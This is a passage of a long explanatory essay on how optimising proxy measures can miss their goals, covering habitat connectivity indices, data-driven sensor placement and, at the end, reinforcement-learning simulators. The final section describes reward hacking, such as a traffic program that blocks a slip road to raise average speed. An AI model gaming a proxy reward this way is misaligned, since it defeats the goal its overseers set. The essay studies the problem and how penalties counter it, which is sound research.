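An optimiser buys the corridor for the first species and enlarges a patch for the second. The map, budget and formula are the same in both columns, so the plans differ only because of the assumed species, and choosing that species is partly a value judgement. The assumption is a little harder to see in IIC, which is 0.03 with the corridor for any species the planner treats as able to use it and 0.02 for any other.

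PC also squares patch areas, so a hectare added to a 50-hectare patch raises the index nearly five times as much as a hectare added to a 10-hectare patch, and the search tends to make large patches larger. PC gives the same score to two linked 10-hectare patches as to a 14.14-hectare patch beside an isolated 10-hectare one. In the linked landscape, frogs from one patch could recolonise the other after a bad year, while the single larger population in the unlinked landscape might be less likely to die out in the first place. The formula does not establish that these two advantages are worth the same to frogs.

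### Field support for PC

Santiago Saura makes the best case for PC from field data in *Quantifying dispersal paths in probabilistic habitat networks*. He helped devise both indices, so this is an advocate's selection, but several different teams did the studies. In south-western Portugal, PC distinguished ponds occupied by European pond turtles from unoccupied ones better than the other network metrics did, and slightly better than habitat suitability alone. In three fragmented Brazilian forests, researchers played recorded calls to find where an insect-eating bird lived and moved. A transformed version of PC was the best predictor of where the bird occurred.

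A study in Catalonia comes closer to the planner's problem because it concerned new habitat. Researchers surveyed the sites of 44 large forest fires, which had created open ground for birds that avoid dense forest. Five of the six species they looked for were more likely to occur on burnt sites that were well connected to existing open habitat, as measured by PC. Nobody had selected these sites for high PC, so the result is evidence about ordinary landscapes.

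Saura also acknowledges that PC does badly in some cases. It multiplies the probabilities of each step, so long routes count for almost nothing. Five steps at 0.5 each give 0.03, whereas IIC gives a five-link route a weight of one sixth. This makes PC suitable for questions about how many animals move. But one or a few migrants per generation may be enough for genetic mixing, and a study of an endangered plant found that genetic diversity correlated more often with IIC than with PC. Planners could reasonably optimise different indices depending on whether they want large populations or genetic diversity.

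### Six metrics in the Dutch River Area

Studies like these often test one or two indices, which leaves open whether a simpler measure would have done as well. Ansink and van 't Veer (2025), in *Evaluating connectivity metrics for biodiversity conservation*, put six metrics into the same regressions. They divided the Dutch River Area, where the Rhine, Waal and Meuse form floodplains among farms and towns, into 1,933 one-kilometre cells. For each cell they used verified records of three red-listed species from 2019 to 2024. The slow worm, a legless lizard, typically moves less than 100 metres, the brown argus butterfly a few hundred, and the great crested newt 100 to 500 metres between ponds.

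Two of the metrics were distances to the nearest patch of habitat, one in a straight line and one weighted by how hard the land was to cross, so that a metre of town counted as much as 100 metres of forest. Two were areas: total habitat in the cell, and woody strips such as hedgerows. The last two were IIC, which linked patches within 500 metres of each other, and PC. The woody strips were of special interest because they are central to the Dutch policy target of 10% "green-blue connectivity".

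Ansink and van 't Veer ran five regressions per species. Three modelled the raw counts, one modelled counts transformed to compress large values, and one modelled only whether anybody had seen the species in the cell. Four of the five controlled for soil, nitrogen deposition, water and built-up land. The table shows the number of regressions in which each metric had a statistically detectable effect at the lenient 10% level. Most metrics appear in only four models per species, because one of the count models kept just two metrics.

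| Metric | Slow worm | Brown argus | Great crested newt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat area | More animals in 4 of 5 | More in 5 of 5 | More in 5 of 5 |
| Straight-line distance to habitat | Fewer in 3 of 4 | Fewer in 4 of 4 | Fewer in 5 of 5 |
| PC | More in 5 of 5 | More in 2 of 4 | Fewer in 2 of 4 |
| IIC | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hedgerows | Fewer in 3 of 4 | No effect | Fewer in 2 of 4 |

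Habitat area was the most consistent predictor. Ansink and van 't Veer describe it as significant in every model, but their results contain one exception, for the slow worm. In the model with compressed counts, an extra 20 hectares of habitat in a cell was associated with about 13% more slow worms, 41% more brown argus and 15% more newts. PC had a detectable effect for the slow worm, but not when the analysis excluded cells without habitat.

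IIC did worst. Ansink and van 't Veer chose the two metrics for the reduced model using LASSO, a method that shrinks weak predictors to zero as a penalty rises, and it dropped IIC first for all three species. They acknowledge that their stopping rule was non-standard. They set the penalty to leave exactly two metrics because one usual rule would have kept none for two of the species, and another would have kept five or six. The choice of the final two therefore deserves less weight than the finding that IIC had no detectable effect in any model that included it.

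A negative association between hedgerows and wildlife could arise without hedgerows doing harm, if they are simply common in farmland that is bad for these species anyway. Ansink and van 't Veer tried to account for this with an instrumental variable, which is something that changed the amount of hedgerow but should not have affected the animals in any other way. After the Second World War, the Dutch government merged small fields into larger ones, which removed many hedges. The instrument combines how finely each cell was divided in 1950 with when the merging took place.

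The instrument predicts today's hedgerows moderately well (a first-stage $F$ of 12.43, where 10 is a traditional minimum). The estimated effects of hedgerows on all three species are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but also very imprecise. For each species, the 95% interval includes a benefit from hedgerows larger than the main estimate for habitat area. So the data don't support the prominence of hedgerows in the Dutch target, but they can't show that hedgerows are useless.

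The habitat map also seems to count hedgerows as habitat, widened by a 6-metre buffer. If so, a regression that holds habitat area fixed compares a hedgerow with the same area of woodland or heath, whereas a farmer chooses between a hedgerow and more crops.

Ansink and van 't Veer also estimate that adding habitat gives 6 to 24 times as much benefit per hectare as reducing the distance to habitat. This estimate deserves much less weight than the regressions.

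The weak point is the estimate that each 400-metre reduction in distance takes 43 hectares of habitat. It is based on the general tendency of cells with more habitat to lie closer to it. A planner could shorten a gap by putting one small patch in the middle, which could take far less land. The abstract of the revised version from April 2026, retitled *Conservation targeting under fragmentation*, describes the comparison as illustrative and keeps the main conclusions.

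The data have other limits. A newt seen in 2021 proves that newts were there, but the population may be dying out. Volunteers return to places where they have already found something, which inflates the counts there. The study used one habitat layer of forest, heath, natural grassland and nature areas for all three species, although the brown argus specialises in chalky grassland and the newt needs ponds. IIC and PC depend on where the patches are, so a more accurate layer for each species might have improved their results.

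Neither index had a correlation above 0.10 with the habitat area of a cell, which is odd because patch areas are the main ingredient of both formulas. The cell values may therefore be weak evidence of how IIC or PC performs as a score for a whole landscape, which is how an optimiser would use it. The 1,933 cells are also only reference designs, shaped by floods, farming and town planning.

### Corridors and their costs

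Connections between habitat patches can still matter when an index of them gives weak results. In a fragmented landscape, small populations die out from time to time, and a patch stays empty unless animals can reach it from elsewhere. As the climate warms, species also need a route to places that are becoming suitable.

Experiments support this. In South Carolina, a team led by the ecologist Ellen Damschen compared patches of open habitat inside pine plantations, some joined by a corridor and some not. Some of the unjoined patches had extra habitat equal to the area of the corridor, so the team could separate the effect of the link from the effect of more land. In 2019, the team reported that the joined patches had about 14% more plant species after 18 years. This is much stronger evidence about cause than a survey can offer, but it doesn't provide the exchange rate between corridors and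 hectares that an optimiser needs.

Evidence about animals using a link is easier to collect but less conclusive. Ovaskainen (2013), writing about Dutch wildlife bridges, pointed out that crossings do not show that an endangered population has become more viable. He cites an earlier review that found no evidence either way on whether the bridges solve the genetic problems of small populations.

Researchers disagree about how to test mapped corridors, too. Iverson, Waetjen and Shilling found that mapped corridors do not consistently predict where wildlife moves or lives. The reply, *Comment on functional landscape connectivity for a select few* (2025), argues that a test is misleading unless it matches the aims and assumptions of the model. That criticism is fair, but it means a corridor map drawn for one purpose needs a new test before planners use it for another.

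Firth, Raulo, Albery and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consider the costs of connectivity when creating a well-connected Earth* that global conservation agendas stress the benefits of connectivity and dismiss its negative effects, despite emerging evidence of them. They call for more field research on these effects and for planners to account for the risks.

Neither index can include these harms as it stands. Every term in PC is positive, so a new link can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. A corridor that lets a fungal disease reach the last healthy newts gets the same score as one that brings in new mates. Saura's point about small numbers makes this problem worse, because an invasive species may need only a few arrivals to establish itself. A route that adds almost nothing to PC for the newts could still let in enough invaders to start a population.

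### Choosing an indicator for England

England's government needed a connectivity measure for a different purpose, to track progress under its 25 Year Environment Plan. *Co-designing an Indicator of Habitat Connectivity for England* (2022) describes how researchers, officials and outside experts chose candidates. They wanted a metric that was transparent, affordable, easy to explain and sensitive to changes that matter to species, among other criteria. A workshop rejected several methods as too complex or too demanding of data, including network approaches and measures based on how closely populations rise and fall together. Three candidates remained:

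- a rule of thumb, the share of habitat patches with another patch within 1 kilometre
- a habitat fragmentation index from NBCCVAT, a government tool for assessing vulnerability to climate change, which scores how much habitat surrounds each habitat cell
- the "speed" measure from Condatis, a program that treats the landscape as an electrical circuit and estimates how easily a species could spread across it.

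The researchers tested these on 96 simulated landscapes. For each of four habitat types in three counties and in England as a whole, they added 1%, 5% or 10% more habitat, either clustered around existing patches or scattered at random.

The rule of thumb failed when new heathland was scattered across England. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.66 because many of the new patches had no neighbour within a kilometre. The score would be even worse as a target, because planners could raise it by destroying isolated heaths. They could not do this with IIC or PC, because removing habitat can never raise either index.

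The other two metrics rose as habitat increased, but the fragmentation index rose more when new habitat was clustered, while Condatis's speed measure rose far more when it was scattered. With 10% more habitat, the speed measure rose by an average of 4,804% in the counties when the habitat was scattered and 34% when it was clustered. Clustering generally helps local populations persist, while scattered stepping stones help species shift their range as the climate changes. Choosing between the metrics therefore means choosing between those goals. The study recommended Condatis if only one metric could be used, mainly because it was more sensitive and more flexible.

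Sensitivity here meant responding to habitat on a map. The simulations contained no animals, so they could reveal flaws in a formula but could not show that a rising score goes with recovering wildlife. The government's *Environmental Indicator Framework Theme D (Wildlife)*, updated in February 2026, reports only the quantity of each habitat and still lists connectivity as under development. The UK did have an indicator based on animal data, *Habitat connectivity*, produced by JNCC, the government's nature conservation adviser. It inferred functional connectivity from how closely population growth at different sites rose and fell together. It is no longer updated, according to JNCC's *UK Biodiversity Indicator Habitat connectivity 2025* (2025).

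### Landscapes optimised for an index

Planners have mostly used IIC and PC to compare a few scenarios or to rank sites one at a time. *A framework for assessing forest habitat connectivity loss and optimising reforestation efforts*, for example, ranked deforested cells near a hydropower project by how much replanting each would raise IIC. This kind of ranking is related to greedy search, which *Optimizing the ecological connectivity of landscapes with generalized flow models and preprocessing* found to work fairly well in practice, although its worst-case results can be arbitrarily bad. Marxan Connect, an extension of a popular reserve-planning program, lets planners use connectivity data in the search, but this is different from maximising IIC or PC itself.

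*Constrained optimization of landscape indices in conservation planning to support ecological restoration* (Justeau-Allaire, Vieilledent and colleagues, 2020) did optimise an index directly. The researchers worked with the managers of a new park in New Caledonia who planned to reforest 200 hectares. The land had to be near existing tracks, in compact blocks, and split about equally between two customary districts. The researchers searched for the plans that met these constraints and had the highest IIC and, separately, the highest effective mesh size. Effective mesh size is the sum of the squared patch areas divided by the landscape area. It equals PC times the landscape area when nothing can cross between patches, so it rewards merging and enlarging patches.

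The researchers knew little about how the local forest species disperse and had too few records to model where those species live. So they used satellite maps of forest cover, and counted each cell of about 23 hectares as forest if trees covered at least 70% of it. The optimiser's guarantee of a best plan applies to that simplified map.

The tutorial for restoptr, the software that grew out of this work, shows what such a search achieves. Given up to 220 hectares to restore, the software uses 219 to join two large forest patches, and effective mesh size rises from 13,668 to 14,248 hectares. The tutorial then finds an alternative in a different region that performs roughly as well, with a score within 10% of the best. That tolerance is too loose to be informative, because the landscape with no restoration scores within about 4% of the best.

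Justeau-Allaire (2022) presented a smaller case in which a connectivity index recovered fully although most of the lost habitat was not restored. Between 1976 and the present, forest had shrunk from 1,984 to 1,819 hectares, and the index, effective mesh size, had fallen from 202.4 to 171.4 hectares. Restoring 36 well-placed hectares brought the mesh size back to 202.6 hectares but still left 129 hectares less forest than in 1976. A species that responds mainly to habitat area, as the three Dutch species seemed to, would have regained only about a fifth of what it had lost.

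Field surveys or population models are needed to test whether the animals in such a landscape would do as well as the index suggests. *Validating network connectivity with observed movement in experimental landscapes undergoing habitat destruction* describes validation of connectivity metrics as rare, particularly across whole landscapes that are losing habitat. The nearest check on PC is a 2009 simulation by Visconti and Elkin, which Saura describes. They modelled populations spread over many patches, worked out how much each patch contributed to survival, and compared the results with the rankings from five metrics. PC was one of only two that did reasonably well when patches were widely scattered and varied in quality. But the simulation assessed the value of patches in given landscapes, so it does not show how the same populations would fare after an optimiser had rearranged the patches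 to maximise PC.

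## Placement studies on reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is much easier to check than a habitat index, which takes years of fieldwork to compare with wildlife. A city can hide some of the readings it already has, estimate them from the rest and compare the estimates with the hidden readings. Monitoring networks therefore show what can still go wrong when a proxy passes this kind of check.

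### From past data to a layout

Most placement methods assume that pollution, traffic or water flow follows a few common patterns. On a still winter day pollution might rise across the whole city, and on a windy day it might drift east. If each day's map is roughly a mixture of such patterns, a few sensors are enough to work out the mixture. *Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction* (Manohar, Brunton and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used version of this approach.

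The planner starts with past maps of the whole field, either measured or simulated. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the $r$ patterns that together reproduce those maps with the least squared error. These patterns form the columns of a matrix $\Psi_r$. Once the sensors are in place, the estimate of the full map is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \Psi_r\,(C\Psi_r)^{\dagger}\,\mathbf{y}.$$

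Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the sensor readings, and $C$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the sensor sites from the full map. The pseudoinverse, marked $\dagger$, finds the mixture of patterns that best fits the readings. Multiplying by $\Psi_r$ turns that mixture into a map.

Suppose there is only one pattern, in which pollution on three streets always has the ratio 1:2:3. If a sensor on the third street reads 60, the estimated map is 20, 40 and 60. The third street is the best site for the sensor because a reading there that is 3 units too high makes the three estimates too high by 1, 2 and 3 units, while the same error on the first street would make them too high by 3, 6 and 9.

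QR pivoting extends this idea to many patterns. It puts the first sensor where the patterns are strongest, subtracts from every other site whatever that sensor already reveals, and puts the next sensor where the remainder is largest. Planners need a shortcut like this because there are more than $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 sites from 1,000.

The score for a layout $S$ is its average squared error:

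$$E(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(x_{i,t}-\hat{x}_{i,t}\big)^2.$$

For $n$ places over $T$ days, $x_{i,t}$ is the true value at place $i$ on day $t$, and $\hat{x}_{i,t}$ is the estimate. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and each is $1/n$ in a plain average. A search can swap one site for another, keep the swap if $E$ falls, and repeat. QR pivoting does not compute $E$. It optimises the score only indirectly, by maximising a related quantity that tends to be high when $E$ is low.

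### What held-out data can check

This score has advantages over a connectivity index. Anyone can read the formula and see what counts as an error, a computer can evaluate it quickly once the past data exist, and planners can test the result on data not used in the design.

Ding and Zhang (2025), in *Optimizing Sensor Placement in Urban Storm Sewers*, used QR pivoting to choose sensor sites in a drainage network in Duluth, Minnesota. Their training data were simulated peak flows at the network's 77 nodes under 250 combinations of rainfall, paving and soil. They then tested the layouts on five real storms and an artificial 200-year storm, none of which they had used to choose the sites. With three sensors, the middle half of the reconstructions had squared errors of 5% to 8% of the variation in the flows. The 200-year storm is a demanding test because the largest artificial storm in the training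 data was a 100-year one. But the "true" flows in every test came from the same simulator, so a mistake in it, such as a misplaced pipe, would affect the test flows as well as the training data.

*Sensor Placement for Urban Traffic Interpolation* instead used recorded traffic, with daily counts of Strava users cycling on 4,958 street segments in Berlin and hourly taxi counts on 8,156 segments in Manhattan. It kept 15% of the segments for a final test and compared several ways of placing sensors on the others. The table gives the average absolute error on the test segments when each method placed as many sensors as the city already had.

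| Layout | Berlin, 34 sensors | Manhattan, 8 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sites | 21.7 | 44.0 |
| Streets on the most shortest routes | 30.3 | 125.4 |
| Streets closest to all others | 40.9 | 98.2 |
| Random sites (median of 1,000 layouts) | 13.4 | 48.7 |
| Active learning (next sensor where the model is least certain) | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| Sites spread as far apart as possible | 11.5 | 48.1 |
| Best of the 1,000 random layouts | 11.1 | 39.4 |

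In Berlin, a typical random layout achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from spreading the sensors out. So most of the gain came from abandoning the existing layout, which was poor for this purpose, rather than from optimising the new one. Berlin shares its bicycle counters evenly among districts and often puts them at prominent spots on main cycling routes, where they may also encourage cycling. In Manhattan, the spread-out layout did worse than the existing sites.

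The best random layouts beat every strategy in the table, but only someone who had already seen the test errors could have picked them, so their advantage is partly due to the optimizer's curse.

Testing on the held-out streets also shows only how well the sensors map Strava users and taxis. Strava counts have a correlation of 0.61 with total cycling, and the people who record rides tend to be young, male and keen on performance. A layout could pass this test and still estimate poorly where children or older people cycle.

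### Averaging by area or by people

Held-out data cannot tell a planner which errors matter most, because the check uses the same weights $w_i$ as the design. Suppose area A covers 90% of a city and holds 60% of its people, while area B covers 10% and holds 40%. Two layouts have these errors:

| | Error in A | Error in B | Squared error averaged by area | Squared error averaged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
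| Layout 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = **3.4** | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 25 = **10.6** |
| Layout 2 | 2 | 2 | **4** | **4** |

Layout 1 scores better if the planner averages by area, and layout 2 scores much better if the planner averages by people. Both calculations use the same sensors and readings, so choosing between them is a value judgement that more data would not settle.

Layout 2 wins once area B gets more than an eighth of the weight, which can happen by accident. If the software divides area B into twice as many grid cells per square kilometre as elsewhere, a plain average over cells gives it about 18% of the weight. Cheng, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Urban Flood Sensor Placement to Monitoring Objectives*, give the same warning about their flood model, whose mesh is finer in some places than others.

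Real networks can have a similar problem. In *Data‐Driven Placement of PM2.5 Air Quality Sensors in the United States*, Kelp, Fargiano and colleagues (2023) designed networks for fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in St. Louis, Houston, Buffalo and Boston, where pollution is generally higher in poorer and less white neighbourhoods. They started with a layout based only on pollution patterns. In St. Louis, this layout put many sensors in outlying areas, where winter haze from farming causes large swings in pollution. The neighbourhoods it covered resembled a random sample of the city in race and income.

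They then changed the rule for choosing each site. Instead of taking the place with the most remaining variability, $v_i$, the new rule takes the place with the highest value of

$$v_i - \gamma\,\eta_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is a penalty for being far from mostly nonwhite or low-income neighbourhoods and $\gamma$ sets how much that penalty counts. In St. Louis, a penalty based on race moved sensors to East St. Louis, near a steelworks, and one based on income moved them to the northern suburbs of Jennings and Ferguson. In Buffalo, neither made much difference.

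The new term did not always direct sensors to the neighbourhoods its name suggests. In Boston, the race-based version favoured South Boston so strongly that Lowell, Lawrence and Brockton, which also have large nonwhite populations, lost sensors. The income-based version covered more of Boston's nonwhite neighbourhoods than the race-based one, but in the other three cities it put some sensors in the richest neighbourhoods. Kelp and colleagues trace much of this to the algorithm's sensitivity to extreme values. They chose $\gamma$ by looking at the resulting maps. A planner who adds a fairness term therefore needs to check which neighbourhoods get sensors.

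The designs also use many more sensors than today's networks. The St. Louis layout has 250, whereas the city had 18 monitors from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 12 from PurpleAir, a network of cheap sensors that volunteers install. Choosing between neighbourhoods would be harder with so few sensors.

### Rare peaks and changing patterns

An average over time can hide a rare event, just as an average over area can hide a crowded district. Suppose one day in 1,000 has heavy smoke. A layout with an error of 2 units on ordinary days and 30 on the smoky day has an average squared error of 4.9. Another layout, with errors of 2.5 and 5, scores worse, at 6.3, although it is far more accurate on the day when people most need the map. Squaring makes the error of 30 count 225 times as much as an error of 2, but that is not enough to outweigh the small differences on the 999 ordinary days.

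*Sensor Placement for Urban Traffic Interpolation* removed every count more than three standard deviations from its street's average, which excluded 0.7% of the Berlin data and 0.4% of the Manhattan data. These counts came from unusually busy days, such as those with large bicycle demonstrations. Removing them makes sense for a study of typical traffic, but it means the results are little help in choosing a layout for police managing a demonstration.

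In *A new approach for determining optimal placement of PM2.5 air quality sensors*, Kelp, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to account for short pollution events when choosing sensor sites. They took daily pollution maps of the United States from 2000 to 2016 and separated slow patterns from fast ones, repeatedly halving the period they analysed. This method preserves episodes of wildfire smoke and trapped winter pollution that simpler methods average out. Of the 1,369 sites they selected, 53% lie west of the 100th meridian, compared with 32% of the EPA's 2,156 monitors.

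Even this method found no patterns shorter than eight days. Kelp and colleagues attribute that to their threshold for a significant pattern, and say that a stricter tolerance would find more short events but also more noise. In their later four-city study, they note that the same pollution maps tend to underestimate pollution in the western states on days of heavy wildfire smoke. The design may therefore understate the events it is meant to capture.

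The national study also shows how a good layout can go out of date. It attributes the eastern tilt of the EPA network to conditions in the 1980s and 1990s, when coal plants, diesel engines and industry made eastern pollution high and variable. Those emissions have since fallen, while western wildfires have increased. The new design assumes that the patterns of 2000–2016 will continue, yet wildfires accounted for 38% of the significant patterns in the period up to March 2011 and 60% in an overlapping period that ended in 2016. If that trend continues, the case for more western monitors gets stronger, but the best sites within the West could change. The study recommends adding monitors and keeping the existing ones, which the EPA needs to check compliance with legal limits.

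The weather can change how well a placement score works from one week to the next. *Data-driven Optimal Sensor Placement for Aerosol Monitoring in the UK* chose five new sites for measuring atmospheric soot. Nobody knows how much a sensor's readings will reduce reconstruction error before it is installed, so the search scored each site by a neural network's estimate of how much a reading there would reduce the network's uncertainty. The researchers then used a historical reference dataset for 2017–2019 to calculate how much each site would have helped.

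Adding stations at the five sites cut the typical error from 0.140 to about 0.114. Any five extra stations would probably have helped somewhat, so the rankings are a better test of the score. For the main score, the rank correlation between expected and actual benefit was 0.61 under easterly winds, 0.27 under northerly, 0.19 under southerly and 0.08 under westerly. Westerly and southerly winds are the most common in several months of the year, so a single validation during an easterly spell would have made the score look much more reliable than it usually is.

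The reference dataset combines a model with observations, and the neural network learned from the same source. The test therefore measures how well the score predicts improvement on that dataset, which may differ from improvement in estimates of the real atmosphere.

### Sites that suit one reconstruction model

The estimate $\hat{x}$ in the error formula comes from a particular reconstruction method, so the search finds sites that suit that method. Operators may later switch to a better method, which those sites may not suit.

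In *Flow Field Reconstruction with Sensor Placement Policy Learning*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated turbulent flow around objects of various shapes and trained a neural network to reconstruct the flow from sensors at the boundaries. For the sphere, with sensors at 10% of the mesh points, they tested the same network on readings from four kinds of layout. The mean squared errors, in units of $10^{-4}$, were 3.1 for evenly spaced sensors, 4.1 for random ones, 6.3 for a classical statistical design and 7.0 for QR pivoting. The last two methods, which are designed to find informative sites, did worst. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network, which reconstructs the flow less accurately from some layouts than from others, even when the sites capture the variation in the flow.

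The comparison with random sites is not quite fair, because the random layout changed for every frame while the two designed layouts stayed fixed. This difference does not explain why evenly spaced sensors did so much better than QR pivoting. Li and colleagues then trained a placement program with the network's own error as its reward, which reduced the error by about 15% compared with even spacing. This removes the mismatch for that network but ties the layout to it even more closely.

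In *PhySense* (2025), with a neural reconstruction model, sites from a standard placement method gave lower reconstruction error than random sites for turbulent flow at every number of sensors tested. For sea temperature with 100 sensors, their error was slightly higher than that of random sites (0.0452 against 0.0439). *Sensor Placement for Urban Traffic Interpolation* lists its use of only one reconstruction model as a limitation. Its ranking of strategies might change with another model.

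Exact sensor sites may matter less than the effort spent choosing them suggests. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) found that regularisation, which stops small errors in the readings from causing large errors in the map, affected accuracy more than the choice of sites did. It concludes that planners need a good enough layout rather than the best one. This is useful for a city because changing the reconstruction software after installation is much cheaper than moving the sensors.

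But constraints can rule out every good layout. In *Data-driven optimization of sparse sensor placement in thermal hydraulic experiments* (2025), restricting where the sensors could go made the reconstruction about 100 times worse. Better software may not make up for a rule that keeps sensors away from the informative places.

AI-generated layouts have the same dependence. *Optimal Sensor Placement via Graph-constrained Flow Matching* trains a generative model on layouts that another algorithm has optimised for a particular reconstruction method. The model can then produce new layouts quickly, but it has learned what makes a layout good only from that method's score.

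### From a good map to a good decision

Even an accurate map may not improve the decision it is supposed to inform. Suppose a city issues a warning when pollution exceeds 100. If the true level is 130 and the map shows 115, the error is 15 but the city still issues the warning. If the true level is 102 and the map shows 98, the error is only 4 but the city issues no warning. The squared error is about 14 times as large in the first case, even though only the second leads to the wrong decision.

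A sensor network can also be optimised for a quantity other than the one engineers need. *Data-driven modeling for flow reconstruction from sparse temperature measurements* (2025) points out that the best sites for reconstructing temperature are no longer optimal if engineers use the same readings to infer how fast the fluid is moving.

*Data-driven strategic sensor placement for detecting disinfection by-products in water distribution networks* (Magklis and Kamilaris, 2025) describes a program that places sensors in drinking water networks to detect harmful chemicals formed when chlorine reacts with organic matter. The operator chooses the program's goal from several options. In tests on a 227-node network in Coimbra, Portugal, the program placed five sensors for each goal. To detect contamination quickly, it grouped them near the tank, where water arrives within five minutes. To protect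 the most consumers, it spread them out towards the dead ends of the network, where some nodes serve 25 or more customer contracts. To find high concentrations, it chose a different set of locations.

The quick-detection layout shows how a sensible objective can miss its purpose. The program measures speed by how soon chlorinated water reaches a sensor, but these chemicals keep forming as the water travels. In the program's formula for one major group of them, concentration rises with time to the power 0.263. If time is counted from the tank and nothing else changes, water that is five minutes old has only about a fifth of the concentration it will have after 35 hours. The program first filters out nodes with low predicted concentrations, which should reduce the problem. The Coimbra results are only a demonstration, though, because the utility supplied quarterly measurements from three nodes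 and the program generated most of the remaining data.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of the purpose more carefully. They modelled the August 2014 flood in a small part of metropolitan Detroit and asked where to put a single water-depth sensor, with 2,576 possible sites. Instead of reconstruction error, they scored each site $\xi$ by its expected information gain,

$$U_Z(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{Y}\Big[D\big(p(z \mid Y, \xi)\,\big\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

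$Z$ is what the planner wants to learn, $p(z)$ describes current beliefs about it, and $p(z \mid Y,\xi)$ describes beliefs after a reading $Y$ at site $\xi$. $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the score measures how much a reading would change those beliefs on average.

They first let $Z$ be six unknown properties of the soil, such as how wet it was before the storm. The best site for learning these moved as the flood developed. They then fixed the time of the reading, kept the flood model and the candidate sites the same, and changed only which prediction the sensor was meant to improve:

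- For the depth at a single point an hour later, the best site was near that point in all three cases they tried.
- For the average depth across a region, the best site was outside the region in all three cases. A distant reading can help if it depends on the same unknown soil conditions.
- For the greatest depth in a region one, two and five hours later, the best site was far away for one region and in or near the region for the other two.

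So a rule such as "put the sensor where you want to know the depth" works for one purpose and fails for another. Changing the weights on three locations also moved the best site from the east of the area to the west. This is weaker evidence, because both sites scored well under every weighting and Cheng and colleagues ran each ranking only once. They also studied only one storm and used a neural network to approximate the flood model.

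They conclude that planners should decide what they need to predict before ranking sites, since more computation cannot fix the wrong target. Their own score has this limitation too, because it rewards any change in beliefs about water depth, including changes that would not affect whether anyone closes a road. For a network meant to trigger warnings, they suggest scoring sites by how much each one would improve the warnings.

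## Simulator experiments in which the true outcome is known

A city can check its pollution maps against hidden sensor readings, but those readings do not show whether better maps lead to fewer people breathing smoke. In a simulator, researchers can also check the final outcome, because they write both the proxy and the true objective as formulas. The optimiser receives only the proxy, and after each run the researchers compute the true objective to see whether it rose or fell. They can also train a second program directly on the true objective to estimate how much improvement was possible.

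The "true" objective is only a formula that somebody chose, and simulated drivers, patients and doctors can do only what the code allows. These experiments can therefore show how and how badly a proxy fails inside a model, but not how often real policies fail in the same way.

### Traffic, pandemic and glucose

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty for straying from a reference policy in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. In 2022, researchers had already used all three as examples of reward hacking. In those experiments, more capable programs often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones, and the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

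In each simulator, a program learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It observes the situation, acts, receives a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that have earned higher rewards.

The traffic program controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers where a slip road joins a motorway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But a program trained on speed learned to park its car on the slip road. The cars behind it could not move, and traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down to let them in.

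This scores well because holding cars on the slip road can raise the average speed. Suppose four of 20 cars are on the slip road. If the four merge, all 20 might travel at 60 km/h. If they never merge, 16 cars travel at 100 km/h and four stand still, so the average speed rises to 80 km/h. A stationary car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing. A limit on delay across the whole road network, like the one in Li and Ke's traffic search, would probably have ruled out this plan.

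In the pandemic simulator, the program sets the level of lockdown for a population using the results of virus tests. The proxy leaves out the political damage caused by certain decisions, which the true reward includes. The program can therefore cause more of that damage without lowering its score.

The glucose program gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. The 2022 experiments reversed these roles, with health risk as the proxy and a measure of cost as the true objective. The same simulator can support either experiment because the researcher decides which formula counts as the true reward.

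Laidlaw and colleagues also needed reference policies for comparison. For traffic, they trained a program to imitate a standard model of human driving. For the pandemic, they mixed real governments' strategies with handwritten ones, and for glucose they used a conventional insulin controller. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated under all three reference policies, so each proxy would have passed the check that planners usually make.

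The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. All the numbers are negative, so closer to zero is better. The scales differ between columns.

| How the policy was produced | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Optimised for the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy plus the best penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
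| Proxy plus the best penalty for unusual situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone led to a larger loss than the reference policy in every case, about 25 times as large in traffic, eight times for glucose and 2.4 times in the pandemic. The traffic figure depends partly on how long the simulation lasts, since delays on the blocked slip road grow without limit.

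These results are good evidence that a proxy can correlate with the goal on ordinary behaviour and still lead to disaster. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose known examples of reward hacking and adjusted the training settings partly to make sure it would occur when no penalty was applied.

### How much a penalty recovered

Of the two kinds of penalty in the table, only the simpler one compares actions. It measures how unusual each decision would be for the reference policy in the same situation. This is easy to compute, but it can miss small changes that add up. If a program gives slightly less insulin than the reference controller at each step, no single dose looks unusual, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

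The other penalty compares the situations the two policies reach, in some versions together with the actions taken there. Nobody can calculate this difference directly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the two policies' situations apart. The program loses reward in situations that the network can easily attribute to the optimised policy. Dangerously high glucose in a patient would trigger the penalty even if every dose had looked normal.

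Training on the true reward gives a rough measure of how much a program could improve on the reference policy. With the best penalty for unusual situations, optimising the proxy achieved about 84% of that improvement in the traffic simulation and 86% in the glucose simulation.

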